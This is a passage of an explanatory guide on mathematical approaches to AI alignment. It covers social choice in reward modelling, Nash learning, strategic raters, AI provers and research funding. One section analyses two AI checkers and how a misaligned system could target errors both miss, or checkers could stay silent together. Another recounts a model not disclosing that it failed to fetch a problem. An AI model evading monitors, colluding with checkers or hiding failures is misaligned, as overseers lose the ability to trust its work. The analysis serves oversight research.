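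Arrow's set-up fits reward modelling well, since raters can disagree in any way and scores always produce a ranking. RLHF avoids having a dictator by breaking the second condition, as the example with the paraphrase shows. It can also break the first. Halpern and colleagues present a 2024 proof by Luise Ge and others that this can happen when a reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can rank answer A above answer B even though every rater prefers B, because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons and the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong. Every standard voting rule meets this condition, so breaking it is a serious defect.

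Developers can relax some of the other assumptions. Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, but developers can also ask raters how strongly they feel. Both theorems assume a rule that involves no chance, but a language model can vary its answers at random, for instance by following a randomly chosen rater each time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of one that gives nobody a reason to lie. However, some answers will follow the wishes of a rater with very unusual views.

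### A policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning from human feedback is the alternative to scores that treats training as a game between two policies. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then look for the policy

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers policy π's answer to policy π′'s. In words, π* is the policy that does best against its toughest rival. This is the equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time against every rival. No policy can be sure of more, because a rival could copy it. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that half is achievable, since the game treats both sides alike.

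With the 100 raters above, the equilibrium policy gives A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%. If one person moves from Ann's group to Ben's, the percentages become 34%, 34% and 32%, whereas the policy trained on scores switches from always giving A to always giving B.

The guarantee covers only the average over the whole population, and it doesn't account for how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, the essay tips win 80% of comparisons, so Nash learning also always gives them, even though low-income students prefer the grant answer in every comparison. Nash learning may also give different answers to two people who ask the same contested question.

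### Choosing the voting rule openly

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make these choices deliberately, starting with who gives feedback. Ideally everyone affected by a system would have a say, but in practice developers could select a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives. Feedback has often come from contractors instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that if those contractors are unrepresentative, the behaviour the system learns does not reflect "society's preferences".

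Developers would also decide what to ask for, such as rankings, ratings or written comments that a language model converts into ratings. Conitzer and colleagues then suggest several ways to combine the feedback:

- A jury ranks the same set of answers, and a voting rule that the developers have chosen merges the rankings before any training.
- A model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developers simulate ratings from a representative population and combine those.
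- The system simulates a vote each time it answers a question.

The last two could make up for an unrepresentative group of raters. But the simulated votes of people who rarely gave feedback would be little more than guesses.

### How much can comparisons lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility can be lost when training uses only comparisons. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the trained policy achieves. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time, but they choose one worth 0.6 over one worth 0.5 only 62% of the time.

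If each person makes only one comparison, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β = 5, and 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A beats any other answer about 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 38% = 50% of the time. The other answers also tie with one another, so nothing in the data distinguishes A from them, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

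Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. Nash learning achieves this bound. RLHF's distortion can be higher, but is at most the square of the bound, about 6.4, if there is no penalty for straying from the starting model. With the usual penalty, it can grow exponentially with β.

That last result is a weaker argument against RLHF than it first seemed. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the problem to a mismatch between the answers that people compare and those the starting model tends to give. Without this mismatch, RLHF with a cap on rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by asking people to compare the model's own answers.

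A policy can do well on average and still serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal bound to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap, by letting the policy give different groups different answers. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The method requires knowing which groups each user belongs to, and it can't help when everyone has to live with the same decision.

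Developers could also ask each person for more than one comparison. With only one each, a population that doesn't care either way looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person reveal the mix of preferences in the population. Developers could then train the AI for whichever measure of welfare they chose.

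### Raters who vote strategically

Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three raters honestly score an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, for an average of 5. The first rater can pull the average down to 4, closer to the 3 they think the answer deserves, by reporting 0. If the developers used the median, the result would be 6 either way, so the first rater would gain nothing by lying.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one dishonest rater can make a policy almost worthless under an existing method for combining preferences. The rater does this by claiming to care a great deal about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody.

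Removing every incentive to lie also limits how well a method can serve the raters overall. Building on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, a method that never rewards lying can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average reward. With 100 raters, that is 1%. Such a method may have to follow one rater, whose favourite answer could be worthless to the other 99, or choose between two fixed answers that are worthless to everybody.

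One proposed compromise estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer and takes the median for each feature. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. However, the method assumes that an AI can adjust each feature independently, and real answers involve trade-offs, such as between brevity and completeness. How much strategic voting matters in practice depends on the raters. A contractor who doesn't know how others voted has little to gain from lying, but an organised campaign using a public feedback button might gain a lot.

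Reaching agreement can be expensive even if everybody is honest. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies N agents, some human and some AI, who exchange messages until their estimates of M objectives are close. Up to constant factors, the number of messages needed is at most

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of states a task can be in, ε is the disagreement allowed and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the second term by 128. D is often the bigger problem, since a task described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states. But the agents in this model differ only in their beliefs. People who want different things could exchange all these messages and still disagree about what to do.

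### A political question

Conitzer and colleagues describe 23 voters choosing among three options. Four rank them A-B-C, four A-C-B, nine B-C-A, four C-A-B and two C-B-A. Applying the formula for Nash learning to the same votes adds a fourth result to their three:

| Rule | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Borda count** | Takes the option with the highest average win rate | C |
| **Instant runoff** | Drops the option with the fewest first places, then counts again | A |
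| **Ranked pairs** | Ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle | B |
| **Nash learning** | Mixes options so that no rival wins more than half the time | B 64%, A 27%, C 9% |

Each rule has a reasonable justification, and no theorem establishes which group of voters should get its way. The theorems also apply only once someone has decided who votes, what the options are and whether votes count equally. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether more experienced raters' votes should count for more. Giving them more weight makes sense for factual questions but is much harder to defend for moral ones. Small children and animals can't vote, so somebody would have to represent them.

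Even the goal is disputed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both have the same average utility, but the product of people's utilities, another standard measure of welfare, is higher for the first. Someone who cares about equality will probably prefer the first too, but someone who cares only about the total will be indifferent.

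Giving each person their own version of the AI system avoids some of these choices, but it may reinforce what people already believe, and it doesn't settle what the system should do when one person's request affects others. The theory is still useful because it shows which choices a developer has already made by pooling everyone's comparisons. But proving that a rule is optimal by some measure doesn't give a company the authority to choose that measure for everyone else.

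### What is still open

Most of these results concern a single prompt and assume enough data to know how people compare every pair of answers. Real training uses a few comparisons per prompt, and the model must then handle new prompts, new answers and people who never gave feedback. Researchers need rules whose guarantees still hold under these conditions. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) is a recent attempt to keep basic voting conditions when developers fit reward models in the usual way. Researchers also have yet to work out how to discourage people from lying about their preferences when a policy can't adjust each feature of its answers independently, and how to stop near-copies of an answer from affecting Nash learning.

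With such a rule, a developer could announce in advance how a model will settle disagreements, and outsiders could check that the model follows the rule. If researchers proved that no such rule exists, developers would have a stronger reason to train separate policies for different groups, or to leave contested choices to users. Meanwhile, developers can record which rater made each comparison, ask each rater for several comparisons, and collect comparisons of the model's own answers.

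## How can someone without machine-learning training work on these problems?

Each of these fields already has tools for some of the problems:

| Training | Problems it suits | First paper to read |
|---|---|---|
| **Philosophy** | Gaps in preferences, shutdown, choices that somebody can predict | Thornley, *The shutdown problem* |
| **Economics** | Honest reporting, contracts, bargaining without carrying out threats | Bergemann and colleagues, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* |
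| **Logic** | Programs that read each other's code, approving a successor | Critch and colleagues, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* |
| **Statistics** | Rare failures, correlated mistakes, learning from raters who disagree | Siththaranjan and colleagues, *Distributional Preference Learning* |
| **Complexity theory** | Debate, estimating what a program does from its code | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* |
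| **Political theory** | Who gets a say, and how to combine what people want | Conitzer and colleagues, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* |

UK AISI also recommends the papers listed here for logic and complexity theory, and points economists to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work on incomplete contracts. The institute's full agenda, *Our priority research areas*, lists separate questions for each discipline, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Some disciplines get much more detail, mainly because the institute and its collaborators have worked on them more, so a short entry doesn't mean a field matters less.

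### Turning a worry into a problem

A theorist can start work once the terms have exact definitions and it is clear what would count as an answer. Many worries about AI do not yet meet these conditions. For example, a developer might use two AI systems to check a third system's work and assume that the two checkers are independent. UK AISI asks what definition of "independent" such plans need.

The simplest definition comes from statistics. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. In general, if each checker misses a share m of errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

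m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 10% and ρ = 0.5, both checkers miss 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5% of errors. The developer expected the second checker to catch 90% of the errors the first let through, but it catches 45%. The independence assumption matters even more when the checkers are more accurate. When each misses 1% of errors, both miss 0.01% if their misses are independent and about 0.5%, or fifty times as many, if the correlation is 0.5.

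Correlation is not a good enough definition, though, because measuring it for every pair of checkers doesn't determine how well the group performs. If the developer adds a third checker with the same miss rate and the same correlation with each of the others, the share of errors that all three miss could be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%, depending on how their misses overlap.

Correlation is also an average over all errors. Suppose both checkers miss every error of one rare kind, which makes up 5% of errors, and each misses one in twenty of the others at random. Each still misses about 10% overall, and about 5% of errors get past both. But a misaligned system that discovers the rare kind can stick to errors of that kind, and neither checker will catch any.

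Two checkers with unrelated weaknesses could also both notice an error and decide not to report it. But some plans need much less than statistical independence. For example, in the 2023 debate protocol, the judge can question identical copies of one debater, as long as the copies can't communicate.

A theorist would still have to define:

- which errors count: a typical sample, or the ones that a hostile system would choose
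- how to sort errors into kinds
- whether a "miss" includes staying silent about an error that the checker noticed
- what each checker may know about the other, since silence is safer for a checker that can predict the other's silence

Somebody would then have to measure:

- how often both checkers miss errors that researchers have planted, for each kind of error (with 200 planted errors and the 10% miss rate, we would expect two joint misses if the checkers are independent and eleven if the correlation is 0.5)
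- whether the planted errors resemble real ones
- which differences between two models, such as their developer or their training data, lower the joint miss rate
- whether the checkers report less when they know who the other checker is

With these definitions, a researcher can work out how likely a harmful act is to get past both checkers if the system under review chooses the error. The calculation requires a limit on how often both checkers miss each kind of error, and each checker's payoffs for reporting and for staying silent. If the checkers always report what they notice, the probability is at most the highest limit for any one kind of error. If they can choose to stay silent, it depends on the equilibrium, which a game theorist could study without training a network.

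### What AI provers change

Once a problem has an exact statement, an AI system may be able to solve it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A newcomer can no longer count on a well-posed problem staying open for the length of a PhD, although *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

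Economists and computer scientists have started to organise their work around this. In July 2026, Google Research held a workshop in Rome at EC, the main conference on economics and computation. The organisers asked for results obtained with AI, and for open problems to test it on (Google Research, *AI-Driven Research in Econ-CS*, 2026). They particularly wanted "moonshots", where progress would be a breakthrough, and "technical logjams", such as a stubborn gap between an upper and a lower bound. Each problem came as a prompt for an AI system, with up to a page on why it was a good problem. The collection, econcs-bench, is public. Slides from the morning's tutorial, *AI-Driven Research in EconCS* (2026), cover theorem proving with AI agents and are a good starting point for a theorist who has never used one.

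#### Conitzer's two problems

The organisers approached the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, among others, and he offered two problems that had been circulating since 2015. One is how to compute the best rule for allocating things among people when the rule can't use chance and all payments must stay within the group. The other is about equilibria in simple security games, where a defender guards targets against an attacker.

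*More on AI and math* recounts that Conitzer first tried both problems on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The model couldn't download the first problem, but it didn't mention this and spent a long time on a guess at what the problem was. The guess was wrong. One of Conitzer's early papers had already solved the problem it guessed, but the model didn't notice this and didn't solve that problem either. Once it had the right problem, it made about as much progress as Conitzer would have expected from a very competent PhD student in a week. It made similar progress on the second problem, and it didn't claim to have solved either.

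An AI system later solved the main form of the first problem. In *Even more on AI and math*, Conitzer describes the proof as well written on the surface but very hard to read. It gave little intuition and worked through complications that would have made most mathematicians look for a simpler approach. Readability matters for alignment because a developer who relies on a theorem needs to know which assumptions it depends on and what happens when they fail.

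#### A comparison with a PhD student

In *Stable Menus of Public Goods*, Fish (2026) tested a model on a problem with a known history. A planner decides which public goods to offer, and each person uses their favourite among them. Every good on offer must have at least t users, and for each missing good, fewer than u people may prefer it to everything on offer. Suppose there are three goods and nine people, whose preferences form a cycle like that of Ann, Ben and Cara, with three people in each position. If t = 4 and u = 7, the planner can offer any one good, because all nine people will use it and at most six prefer any given missing good. If u = 6 instead, no menu works. The general question is how large u must be, compared with t, to guarantee that a suitable menu exists.

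Two senior researchers wrote up their progress in 2020. Fish then joined them as a first-year PhD student, and the three published stronger results in 2025. In May 2026 Fish gave the 2020 notes to GPT-5.5 Pro to see whether it would do as well:

- In three attempts to prove that a menu always exists under some condition, the model matched the 2025 result each time.
- In three attempts to find cases with no suitable menu, it found nothing new. The notes contained a conjecture that no better cases existed, which the 2025 paper had disproved.
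- In three more attempts, the prompt warned that the conjecture was probably false. The model failed twice and produced a flawed proof once.

Fish concludes that the model was slightly less effective than the student, but calls the student's advantage fragile. When the model started from the 2025 paper, it found better cases than the paper's in all ten attempts. These cases resembled a construction in the paper. That construction probably helped the model more than knowing that the conjecture was false, which had not been enough on its own.

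The model also tended to stop too early, making almost trivial changes in eight of its ten attempts to improve the paper's other bound. The one substantial improvement came from a prompt with hints about promising directions. These results come from a single problem and a model from the spring, so the ranking may already be out of date.

#### Questions without a fixed target

AI agents do worse when nobody has told them exactly what to prove. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

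The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the human authors' ideas. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the design, and finished with more than half the budget unspent.

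There were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer a leading model, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. The questions were about machine learning, so we can only guess how agents would do on a conceptual question such as what "independent" should mean.

### What is left to people

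The experiments suggest that people should spend less time on proofs and more on choosing definitions. The algebra in the two-checker example takes a minute. The hard part is deciding whether silence counts as a miss, which depends on what the developer is worried about.

People also have to check that a formal statement means what they intended (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*), because a proof checker such as Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. In one of Fish's trials, the model "proved" a better bound by adding an assumption that made the problem much easier. If somebody had written that assumption into the formal statement, Lean would have accepted the proof.

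Checking formal definitions is practical work in game theory because many of them are new. When Morrison proposed Nash's theorem as a challenge for AI provers in *Nash equilibrium existence theorem*, Lean's main mathematical library contained no game theory. Two groups presented Lean libraries for economics at the Rome workshop, both called EconCSLib. A game theorist who can't write Lean can still read a definition of equilibrium with a colleague and notice that it leaves out, say, mixed strategies.

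Finally, someone has to argue that a theorem is relevant to real systems. For example, no theorem prover can check whether the assumptions behind Marklund and colleagues' bound on safe objectives fit what people actually want.

### What the 2026 proofs mean for game theory

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, leaving some results in game theory without support. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. The problem is to decide whether a list of simple either-or conditions can all be true at once. The new algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, which grows more slowly.

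Two of the affected results concern equilibria and persuasion. In 2015 Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein used the hypothesis to show that, in games where each player has N options, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff takes about N^(log N) steps. Aviad Rubinstein used it to show that it is similarly slow to find a nearly optimal way of revealing information to the players of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

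Neither problem has become easy. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow stresses that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. Theorists could probably recover nearly the same limits from a weaker assumption, such as that 3-SAT always takes more than 2^(n^0.99) steps on the hardest large cases. The new algorithm doesn't contradict that assumption. Fortnow also writes, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that the algorithm will never beat the standard method for solving such problems in practice.

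Other hardness results never depended on the hypothesis, so they still hold. Deciding whether players have a safe improvement that only rules out certain actions is NP-complete. Finding even one Nash equilibrium is at least as hard as any other problem in PPAD, a class for which nobody has an efficient general method.

Theorists should be more careful about which conjectures they build on. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces an older draft on why people believed two similar conjectures, one about finding three numbers that add up to zero and the other about shortest paths in a network. One main reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. Both conjectures have since been disproved. When a paper names its assumption, readers can at least see which results depend on it.

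#### Zero-sum games

In November, OpenAI's AI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints. Solving a two-player zero-sum game is a linear programming problem. A player chooses a probability for each option to maximise v, subject to earning at least v on average against each of the opponent's options. Finding the equilibrium policy in Nash learning from human feedback is also a linear programming problem if the list of possible answers is fixed.

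Computers could already solve such games efficiently, but Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations in earlier methods could grow with the number of digits in the data. With the new algorithm, the limit on operations depends only on how many options the players have, so changing a payoff from 5 to 5.000001 no longer raises it. The theorem is satisfying, but it makes little difference to anyone training a model.

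A related result may matter more to theorists. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* (Kalai, 2026) also lists the first known polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games in which chance plays a part and the players can see everything that has happened. A debate in which both sides see every statement has a similar form, but the algorithm needs a list of all possible positions, and a debate in ordinary language has too many to list.

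### Funding, programmes and venues

The Alignment Project's first round was open to researchers from many disciplines and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Grant holders can also get computing resources and advice from an alignment researcher. The backers include Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, OpenAI and Anthropic.

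According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, as of August 2026, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute expects to run other academic grant programmes and will list them on its grants page. The expected reopening date of summer 2026 on the agenda page is out of date.

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers, lists Abram Demski's project on when to trust a more capable reasoner. Each MATS intake has an application deadline.

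Researchers can publish most of this work in their own fields. Google Research's list of venues for economics and computation includes:

- EC, WINE and SAGT, which specialise in the area
- STOC, FOCS and SODA, for theoretical computer science
- AAAI and NeurIPS, for AI

Conitzer and colleagues presented their case for social choice at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and Thornley published the shutdown theorems in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. The Rome workshop didn't publish proceedings, so participants could submit the same work elsewhere. For early drafts, the Alignment Forum is quicker than any of these, and the comments can be as thorough as a referee's report.

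### How such projects fail

A common mistake is to make a problem solvable by assuming away the danger. Carroll's theorem on linear contracts leaves out sabotage, which may look like a technicality to an economist because it usually is one when the agent is a person or a firm. Before starting, it helps to write down the worst thing the AI system could do and check that the model allows it.

Other projects, like several of the results on trust, end with a theorem that depends on a condition nobody can check. Such a theorem can still be a step forward, but a developer can't act on it until somebody finds a measurable substitute for that condition.

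A project can also fail because people claim more than its theorem proves, as Thornley argues they did with the theorems on expected utility. Posting the theorem's exact statement early, with every assumption, is an easy way to find out whether the claims go too far.

Another risk is that someone else, or an AI system, solves the problem first. *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Gasarch, 2026) takes up one of the best-known questions in fair division, how many steps it takes to divide a cake so that nobody envies anyone else, and that question now has matching bounds. Before committing a year to a problem, a researcher should search the last few months' papers and give the exact problem statement to the strongest available model. If the model solves it, the researcher can work on what the result means, or on a question whose definitions are still in dispute.

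The last failure, which is harder to notice from inside a university, is that a theorist can work for a long time on a question whose answer no developer would use. A theorist can check for this by asking someone who trains or tests AI systems what they would do if the answer were yes and what they would do if it were no. If they would do the same thing either way, the problem probably needs to be stated differently.
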